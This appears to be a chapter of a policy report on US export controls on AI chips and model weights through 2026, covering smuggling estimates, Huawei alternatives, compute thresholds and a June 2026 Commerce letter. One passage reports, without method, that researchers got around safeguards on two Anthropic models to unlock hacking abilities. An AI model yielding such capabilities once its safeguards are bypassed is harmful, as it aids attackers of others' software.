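Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China.

The researchers first estimated how many chips had left legal channels. Indictments and press investigations alleged the diversion of about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this figure to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Guided partly by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, they assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. The result depends mostly on this rate. For example, if investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips,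 the true total is 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent. The researchers' middle estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other method used sales inside China, where dealing in these chips is legal. The researchers multiplied the probable number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold in a year, from 204 to 12,000. They added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers and estimated a total of 700,000 chips.

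Other estimates are similar. For 2024, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the figure at about 140,000 chips. But the three sets of figures are not independent, because Epoch AI borrowed much of their model for the dealer method and ChinaTalk based its 2025 estimate on theirs. All of them depend heavily on a few cases. In the largest, the US Justice Department accuses employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. When that news broke, ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 chips to 312,000.

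Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose dealings led to the November 2026 rule, account for almost 90 percent of the alleged diversion in Epoch AI's database. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion, and that Nvidia had catalogued servers holding about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

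The 86,000 processors that Nvidia did find may matter just as much as the missing ones. If they are the same mix of models, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Megaspeed's rentals to Chinese customers were generally legal at the time, and Chinese companies could use the chips without moving any across a border.

### Rented computing power

Rental is the largest and least certain item in ChinaTalk's count. The estimate starts from known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and applies a multiplier to allow for undiscovered ones. Cloud companies would not disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power.

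Rental volume was growing quickly before the latest rule. In October 2026 ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relied on the South China Morning Post, estimated that China would have remote access to foreign computing power equal to 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If that forecast had come true, rental alone would have equalled the total ChinaTalk found from all four sources.

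ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips abroad for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over such a long distance. That seems wrong, because the chips exchange results with one another inside the data centre during training, and a developer in Beijing only has to send the data once and collect the model at the end. Chinese rules on moving user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

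The November 2026 rule should reduce chip rental in Southeast Asia, but it relies on BIS's power over exports, so it does not cover chips that stay in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. Closing both routes would require enacting the remote access bill that the House has passed.

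### How far behind Chinese models are

By late 2026 most estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the leading American ones. Dan Wang gives that range in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* and says the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap may reach nine months. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts it at several months or more.

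Earlier in the year the gap looked smaller. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* reports that Stanford researchers concluded in April that China had nearly erased the American lead. In July, Chow (2026) described the gap as narrowing in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* That month the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, notes that independent evaluators ranked it third on a leading index, behind two American systems. The estimates disagree partly because they use different measures. A ranking shows the order of the models but not the time between them, so a model in third place could be one month behind or nine.

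Is a gap of six to nine months large or small for a country with a seventh of the computing power? Suppose the computing power in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year, and one side always has 1/k as much as the other. Computing power alone would then put that side behind by

gap in years = log k / log g

If g is 4, roughly the rate of recent years, a sevenfold disadvantage means a delay of 1.4 years, or about 17 months. A gap of six to nine months would imply a disadvantage of only two to three times. The calculation is crude, because a country's total computing power is not the size of its largest training run, and a company with few chips can put a larger share of them into one model. Still, it suggests that something has kept Chinese models closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would predict.

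Researchers disagree about what that is. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) credits China's open approach. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models, others build on them, and the laboratories then use the improvements. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its companies extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, agrees and also attributes the progress to smuggled chips and foreign data centres. Anthropic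 competes with the Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but it can also see attempts to copy its models that outsiders cannot.

The controls probably account for some of the six-to-nine-month gap, but none of these sources estimates how much. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites public statements by leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek that limited access to advanced chips is their major constraint. Brookings notes that Chinese companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone. The two causes are hard to separate because a company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to raise the money for them.

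### What China has built instead

On 1 December 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek said the software already handles large-scale traffic from real users. *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives figures for the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory. With prompts averaging about 98,000 tokens (the chunks into which a model divides text), half of the replies began within 277 milliseconds. Each reply then came out at about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

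This is good evidence that Huawei's chips can substitute for Nvidia's in inference (running a finished model), but "large-scale" could mean anything from a small part of DeepSeek's traffic to most of it. The hardware also reflects the memory shortage. Huawei makes one version of the 950 with ordinary memory for reading the prompt, which needs more calculation, and another with high-bandwidth memory for writing the reply, which needs constant access to memory.

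Training on Huawei's chips is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, June 2026) reports that Huawei chips have since refined a DeepSeek model, but that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with the rest of the process. Software is one reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the Chinese programming tools bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training.

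There are signs that Chinese companies are moving to domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei hardware and software by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs, and Huawei lacks a leading AI laboratory to find the faults in its chips, so each has a strong reason to help the other.

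It is unclear whether the controls caused this, because China had set out to replace foreign chips long before October 2022. Huawei released its AI software in 2018, and the Made in China 2025 plan is older. Chinese officials also pushed buyers towards domestic chips even when American ones were available. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a Chinese debate in which many concluded that the country should not depend on imports that Washington could stop at will. Sales of the H200 stalled repeatedly even after the US approved them.

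The controls changed what private companies were willing to do. DeepSeek and its competitors used Nvidia's chips when they could, but scarcity gave their engineers a reason to spend months improving Huawei's software. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* links the growth of Huawei, Cambricon and others to Nvidia's absence from the market, and finds that competition is mainly in inference. The controls probably sped up software development and the adoption of Chinese chips by a year or more, but they did less for the scarce parts, memory and lithography, where the obstacle is know-how rather than demand.

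### Toolmakers and lost sales

Causes are just as hard to separate among the makers of chipmaking equipment. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, roughly doubled its revenue between 2022 and 2024, from about 14.7 billion yuan to 29.8 billion. Chinese factories replacing foreign tools with domestic ones could explain that growth, but American companies were also selling more to China. In early 2024 China accounted for over 40 percent of sales at both Applied Materials and Lam Research, because its factories were buying large numbers of older machines that the rules still allowed. Chinese and American toolmakers both gained from a building boom that the controls helped to start.

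The best-known study of American suppliers' losses is a 2024 paper by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors. They estimated that export controls reduced the market value of affected American suppliers by $130 billion, and found that the suppliers' profits, employment and bank lending also fell. Suppliers also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, and did not replace them with new ones in the United States or allied countries. The study covers controls on named Chinese customers, so it does not isolate the effect of the 2022 chip rule.

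Nvidia's loss was more direct. After Washington stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, the company reported losing $2.5 billion in sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. By then, Chinese customers had bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s.

But chipmakers can sometimes sell elsewhere the chips they cannot sell in China. CNAS (2026) argues that chipmakers cannot produce enough AI chips in 2026 to meet demand, so a chip that does not go to China goes to another buyer. While the shortage lasts, the lost Chinese sales cost Nvidia little. The cost will grow if demand weakens after Chinese customers have got used to Huawei, as South Korean chipmakers got used to domestic hydrogen fluoride.

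### Whether AI chips were a chokepoint

Few companies could make advanced AI chips in 2022, and China has already spent more than four years trying to replace those chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. AI chips so far meet the tests of having few suppliers and being slow to replace. They only partly meet the test of having no ready substitute, because Huawei's chips are now useful for inference but remain a poor replacement in the largest training runs. AI chips were therefore a chokepoint for training and are gradually ceasing to be one for inference.

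Clayton and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of the remaining leverage. By ChinaTalk's count, about 68 percent of the computing power available to China comes from foreign-designed chips that it bought, smuggled or rented. If we treat Chinese chips as another version of the same input and use a σ of 2, losing all of that 68 percent would multiply China's costs by about 3.1. The controls have never cut off nearly that much. They raised the price and lowered the quality of what China could get, but left several ways to get it.

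### The arguments for and against the controls

Supporters of the controls argue that Chinese companies cannot make enough chips and that their output is falling further behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei's computing power at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, and argues that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's total even if it made a hundred times as many chips. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. By ChinaTalk's count, those chips would also double China's current computing power. On this view, the controls do not need to be perfect, because smuggled or rented chips are still fewer, later and more expensive than chips from a normal supplier.

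Critics reply that a large lead in chips has produced only a small lead in models. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* accepts that the controls might gain the United States time but says they are no substitute for investing in American talent and research. A lead of six to nine months is valuable only if the United States uses it. Supporters can answer that without the controls the gap might have been zero or China might have been ahead, and nobody can show otherwise.

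The strongest case against the controls concerns their long-term effects. By withholding Nvidia's chips, Washington gave Huawei the best customers it could have had, and those customers are now fixing its software. Once they have switched, American companies may lose the market permanently, and Washington will have no supply left to withhold. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the belief that the United States can lock in its lead through chips, cloud services and better models. A 2025 forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that China has a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when Chinese engineers might have mastered EUV lithography and American data centres might be short of electricity.

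The counterargument is that Beijing wanted independence anyway, so selling China more chips would have delayed Huawei's software but not ended its effort to get there. China's remaining weaknesses are in items that the United States and its allies still control. Epoch AI calculates that even in a deliberately optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

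Better data could settle some of these disagreements, including those over how many chips China has smuggled and rented, how quickly Chinese companies will learn to make high-bandwidth memory, whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model, and how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. Cloud companies could quickly show how many chips China rents if a government required them to report their Chinese customers.

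Even perfect data would not settle other disagreements, because they are about which years matter. Anthropic built its case for tighter controls around two scenarios for 2028. People who expect AI to transform military and economic power before 2030 will accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a lead now, while those who expect a slower contest will consider that a bad trade, even if they agree with the first group on every estimate of chips and models.

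### Why there is no clean comparison

To measure the effect of the chip controls, we would need to compare China with a similar country that never faced them, and no such country exists. Britain, France and Japan could buy Nvidia's chips freely throughout, but none had as many AI companies as China, as large a home market or a government as determined to replace foreign technology.

Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't work either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first rule, and demand for AI chips rose sharply everywhere. Chinese buyers would have run short of chips in 2023 even without the controls, as American buyers did. Washington also tightened the restrictions in stages between 2020 and 2024, so a before-and-after study would have to choose which of those years count as "before".

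If Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, faster American progress also improves Chinese models, so the performance gap between the two countries' models understates how much the chip shortage has slowed China's progress.

The H20 ban of 2025 was the closest thing to an experiment. Within three months, dealers had sold at least $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China, and during that year Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's main source of AI computing power. Restoring the supply in July should have shown whether customers would go back to Nvidia, but Chinese officials then told companies not to buy the H20.

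## Controls on AI model weights, 2023 to 2026

The chip controls restrict the hardware used to train AI models. In January 2025 BIS also tried to control the trained models, by requiring a licence to send the weights of the most powerful ones abroad. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, a number taken from a presidential order of October 2023. BIS never enforced this control and removed it in November 2026. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department sent one company a letter barring it from giving foreigners access to two models, without using any threshold.

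### From a reporting rule to an export control

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences. They had to report how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found, but the order did not require them to get permission to release or export a model. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

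A week earlier, BIS had put the same number into export law through the Diffusion Rule, which added ECCN 4E091 to cover the weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS chose weights because a model's design and supporting code are often public or easy to copy, while producing the weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who holds the weights can also remove safeguards against uses such as weapons development more easily than someone who only sends questions to the model.

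The 10^26 threshold mostly marked the limit of foreign availability in early 2025, and that limit was bound to change. BIS explained that controlling smaller models would be ineffective because their weights were already stored all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities significantly easier, but BIS did not base the threshold on a particular danger found at 10^26.

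To count operations, an exporter had to include the main training run and any later training. BIS gave a simplified example of a model with a single layer of N weights. Each piece of training data takes about 2N operations to pass through the model and another 4N to correct the weights, so training on D pieces takes

operations = 6 × N × D

The same formula gives a fair estimate for a large language model if N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of training tokens. A model that uses a trillion weights per token would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

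Exporters of controlled weights needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would apply a presumption of refusal. BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other trusted places, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan. These companies could store weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if they met security standards. The control also covered weights that a foreign company had trained on chips subject to American export controls. BIS did not restrict access to models over the internet, so a customer in Shanghai could have kept using a controlled model without receiving its weights.

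### How a new open model could free a closed one

BIS exempted all open-weight models. Small research groups and companies used them, and BIS judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It then knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could also train an open model further without a licence, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the training operations, whichever was higher.

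A second exemption covered closed models that had fallen behind the best open one, since nobody would bother to steal weights when they could download better ones. An official applying it would have taken these steps:

1. Find the most capable open-weight model, using a range of common benchmarks.
2. Estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
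3. Exempt every closed model trained with fewer operations than that.

Suppose matching the best open model would take 5 × 10^25 operations. This is below 10^26, so the exemption has no effect. Then a company releases a better open model that would take 5 × 10^26 operations to match.

| Closed model | Training compute | Before the new release | After the new release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 × 10^25 | Free | Free |
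| B | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Free |
| C | 6 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

The new open release would have raised the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 for everyone, freeing model B from control even though B itself had not changed. BIS also specified that better training methods would not lower the estimate, so a decontrolled model would not become controlled again.

The exemption was flawed because it compared models by operations rather than capabilities. BIS believed that companies with closed models had secret methods for using computing power more efficiently. If B's developer had methods three times as efficient as the published ones, its 2 × 10^26 operations would be equivalent to 6 × 10^26 operations using published methods. B would then be better than the new open model, but its weights could still be exported freely.

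Still, this treated foreign availability more carefully than the old computer limits had, which officials raised by hand, often late. It also meant that any company could loosen American controls by releasing a good open model. If BIS had been enforcing the entry in July 2026, the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would probably have freed many closed American models from control.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

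Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter had to apply for a licence under 4E091. By the strict definition the entry is a false alarm because it never gave anyone leverage, though it could not have done so without enforcement.

The rule nevertheless stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule cancelling parts of it for review, then withdrew the new rule about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports.

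Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress can use a fast procedure to reject it. Commerce replied that the announcement was only a first step towards a future regulation.

In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026), GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned cancellation in its announcement was not final. But GAO found that the order to stop enforcing was final, applied to every company and removed obligations that the law still contained, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had compared its announcement to an ordinary choice about which cases to pursue. GAO answered that setting priorities leaves the underlying duties in place, while Commerce was acting as if those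 duties no longer existed.

GAO could not force Commerce to act, and its decision did not revive the control. But the decision shows how weak a listed threshold can be without support from the officials who apply it. BIS formally ended the control on 19 November 2026, when it removed 4E091 in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. Morrison Foerster mentions no new entry for weights in its place.

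### Where compute thresholds survive

Other governments still use training compute to decide which developers must test and report on their models, but not to decide where a model may be exported.

| Measure | Threshold | What developers above it must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26 | Report training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
| ECCN 4E091 | 10^26, closed models only | Get a licence to send weights abroad | Removed November 2026 |
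| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, secure the model | Obligations began August 2025 |
| California's frontier AI law | 10^26 | Publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents | Took effect January 2026 |

California places further duties, including a published safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025 that requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

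The European threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can argue that it does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a smaller model it judges capable enough. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt. An error in the European threshold may lead a company to write some unnecessary reports or require the Commission to add a model individually, whereas an error in the BIS threshold could have lost a company a foreign sale.

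### Does training compute measure capability?

BIS called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and pointed to research showing that models improve as developers use more of it. It added an important condition, which is that the relationship holds for a fixed model design. Designs and training methods keep improving, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the performance that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take, t months later,

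operations = 10^26 × 2^(−t / 8)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 by January 2027, an eighth of the original amount. Epoch AI's range for the halving time was roughly 5 to 14 months, which gives between 4 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25. A fixed threshold would therefore let through models as capable as those it had once controlled. For example, DeepSeek published V3 less than three weeks before BIS issued its rule, and reported results comparable to those of leading closed models, using a thirtieth as much training compute as the threshold.

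Training compute also doesn't reliably indicate which of the largest models are most capable. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, a weaker model released about six months earlier. This was partly because developers had changed how they use their computing power. They now train models to reason at length before answering, and a model that works longer on each question can solve harder ones with no change to its weights. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this undermines rules based on training compute, because a model's abilities then depend partly on how much its user is willing to spend.

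The best defence of the threshold is that it was only meant to be a first filter, as Heim and Koessler argued in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds. Before training begins, developers know roughly how much compute they will use. Outsiders can estimate it, and measuring it costs little. Regulators can use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide what to do about them.

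This answer works well for the European law, where crossing the threshold leads to closer scrutiny, but less well for 4E091. BIS presumed refusal as soon as a model crossed the threshold, and its second test could only remove models from control. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have stayed outside the entry, whatever anyone discovered about it. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

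### How many developers can reach 10^26?

A threshold is easier to administer if it covers only a few companies. If a large cluster of H100s achieves 40 percent of the chip's rated speed on 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about ten months on 10,000 chips and one month on 100,000. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

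Almost no one could train a model at this scale in 2023, but that soon changed. In February 2025, a month after the rule took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimated was trained with several times 10^26 operations. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the European threshold of 10^25. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with the number of new models above each threshold growing every year.

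Companies far behind the leaders, including foreign ones, still eventually pass any fixed threshold. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, a company whose largest run is a sixteenth the size of the leader's will pass the threshold two years after the leader does. On the assumptions above, Huawei's Horinger data centre has enough computing power for a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks, if its software could keep all the chips working together on one model. That would be difficult, given the trouble DeepSeek had training on Huawei's chips, but the software may improve.

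Defenders can accept all this and raise the threshold as the field grows. Kumar and Manning calculated that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the workload manageable. But it would share a drawback with the indexed computer limits that the National Academies discussed in 1991, because a model that was dangerous at 10^26 operations does not become safe when somebody trains a larger one. Officials therefore need to decide whether they want to watch the leading developers, which a moving threshold suits, or to restrict a particular capability, which a fixed threshold suits only until training methods improve.

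### Can weights be held at a border?

BIS presumed it would refuse licenses to export model weights, even to friendly countries, because weights are easy to copy and a single leak could make further copying impossible to prevent. American encryption controls had failed largely for that reason.

Model weights take up little storage. At one byte each, a trillion weights fill a terabyte. The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required special protection for any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. For a terabyte, that means any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second, far slower than an ordinary home connection. Companies would have had to keep the weights on machines that held no other organisation's data and to limit how fast information could leave through every interface. These precautions are demanding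 for a customs rule, though they make sense for a laboratory worried about theft.

Under the exemption for open models, a company could publish its weights worldwide without a licence but, oddly, needed one to sell them privately to a bank in Brazil. BIS accepted this because it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones, but the exemption left the most important decision, whether to publish the weights, to the developers.

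Distillation is a bigger problem, because a foreign company that trains its model on a closed model's answers never needs the weights. BIS tried to address this through its rule for counting training operations. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations spent generating that data and, if the other model was closed, the operations spent training it. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model, a fifth of them on answers from a closed model that took 3 × 10^26 to train. The small model would count as having used at least 3.05 × 10^26 operations and would need a licence.

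The clause was clever but would have been hard to enforce, because BIS would have had to know where a foreign company's training data came from. The control applied to foreign models only if their developers had used chips under American jurisdiction. It also exempted developers who published the finished model, as most Chinese laboratories do. American companies are better placed than a licensing officer to stop distillation because they can see suspicious patterns of questions in their own records, though they have to distinguish distillation from heavy ordinary use.

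The threshold was still reasonable as a first filter, because it identified the few sets of weights that most needed guarding and attached security standards to them. Good security might have delayed a thief by months or years, even if it could not keep the weights secret forever. The government could have directly required American developers to maintain such security, without an export control, and that would also have protected weights stored in the United States.

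Weights also fit the definition of a chokepoint poorly. Few companies can produce the best ones, but most estimates put Chinese models only six to nine months behind. Withholding the best weights delays a rival only until its own companies or an open release catches up, which currently takes less than a year. By comparison, Chinese chipmakers have already spent several years trying to replace advanced chips.

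### The letter of June 2026

The Commerce Department's only effective restriction on AI models came from outside the control list. In a letter on 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export.

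Public reports traced the order to a warning from another American company. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), researchers had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the company maintained that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

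Commerce first loosened the order on 26 June, when Lutnick sent a letter allowing access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick noted that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing such models. Four days later he withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risk (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

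The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, the same kind of single-company order that BIS had sent Nvidia and AMD in August 2022. Lutnick cited the power to impose interim controls under Section 1758, which BIS had previously used only for the satellite-image software. He also cited a rule that lets BIS require licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

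Mayer Brown's lawyers identified several new features in this use of the powers. BIS had previously treated weights or source code as items it could control, but never a model as such. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the code, was not an export. Officials had used a rule about particular countries' intelligence services to restrict every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. Congress was still considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked it. In November, five months later, BIS restricted remote computing by controlling the chips, and did not claim that renting them out was an export. That approach has a much stronger legal basis, although the situations differ, since Anthropic was offering a model and a data centre offers machines.

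Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the court has neither upheld nor rejected the legal theory, and officials could try it again.

### What officials gain and lose with case-by-case power

| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | Copies of the weights | The models, including use over the internet |
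| Reason a model was covered | 10^26 operations and closed weights | Officials' judgement of the risk |
| Foreigners affected | Everyone except qualifying companies from trusted countries | Everyone |
| Notice | Published, with four months to comply | Private and immediate |
| Time in effect | Never enforced | 18 days |

The letter's clearest advantage was speed. BIS took 27 months to control peptide synthesizers under Section 1758, whereas Anthropic's models went offline the day the letter arrived. Officials also acted on the models' reported capabilities, which avoids the argument about training compute. Enforcing 4E091 would not have helped in June, because the concern was foreigners using the models over the internet, which BIS had deliberately left uncontrolled. A letter can also cover a dangerous model that falls below any threshold, and officials can withdraw the letter in a day if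 the developer fixes the problem.

The power affects companies that never receive a letter. Under pressure from the administration, OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary route in the president's June order, S&P Global (2026) reports. This leverage is useful to the government, but it applies to American companies rather than to China.

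The order's first drawback was its unpredictability. An exporter could estimate a model's training operations, but no developer could have worked out from published rules that Fable 5 needed a licence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria the department had used and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. The second question, about foreign availability, matters a great deal because if Anthropic was right that other models shared the weakness, the order took two models away from everyone and denied foreign hackers very little. 4E091 at least had a procedure for checking foreign availability.

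Case-by-case power also removes some checks on mistakes. Kessler said the letter did not need review by the State, Defense and Energy departments, which take part in ordinary licensing decisions. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the models and that another part of the Commerce Department does such assessments. That may be true, but outsiders have not seen the evaluation and cannot judge it. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic because of its separate dispute with the Pentagon, and argued that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing its reasons. A secret standard also makes it hard for a court to protect a company if its code or model counts as speech, a question American courts left unsettled after the encryption cases.

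Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company had just lost its main products for over two weeks and had an obvious interest in stricter limits on officials, but members of both parties made similar complaints at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

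Foreign customers may switch to other suppliers. A company in Germany that had built its products on Fable 5 lost them overnight without explanation, and Chinese open-weight models became more attractive because no government can switch them off remotely. Stratfor warned that limits on releases could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell abroad. Eighteen days is probably too short for many customers to have switched, but Japanese chemical makers permanently lost South Korean buyers because of a licensing change that never became a ban.

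Letters often come before a public rule. The chip rule of October 2022 followed BIS's letters to Nvidia and AMD and showed everyone where the limits were, but no such rule followed here. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for advanced models but kept it secret, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Mayer Brown suggested a more open approach. BIS would use a temporary category of the control list, the one it had used for the satellite software, to publish the technical features that worry it, so that developers could test their own models before release. BIS has not taken this up, and since November its control list has had no entry for model weights.
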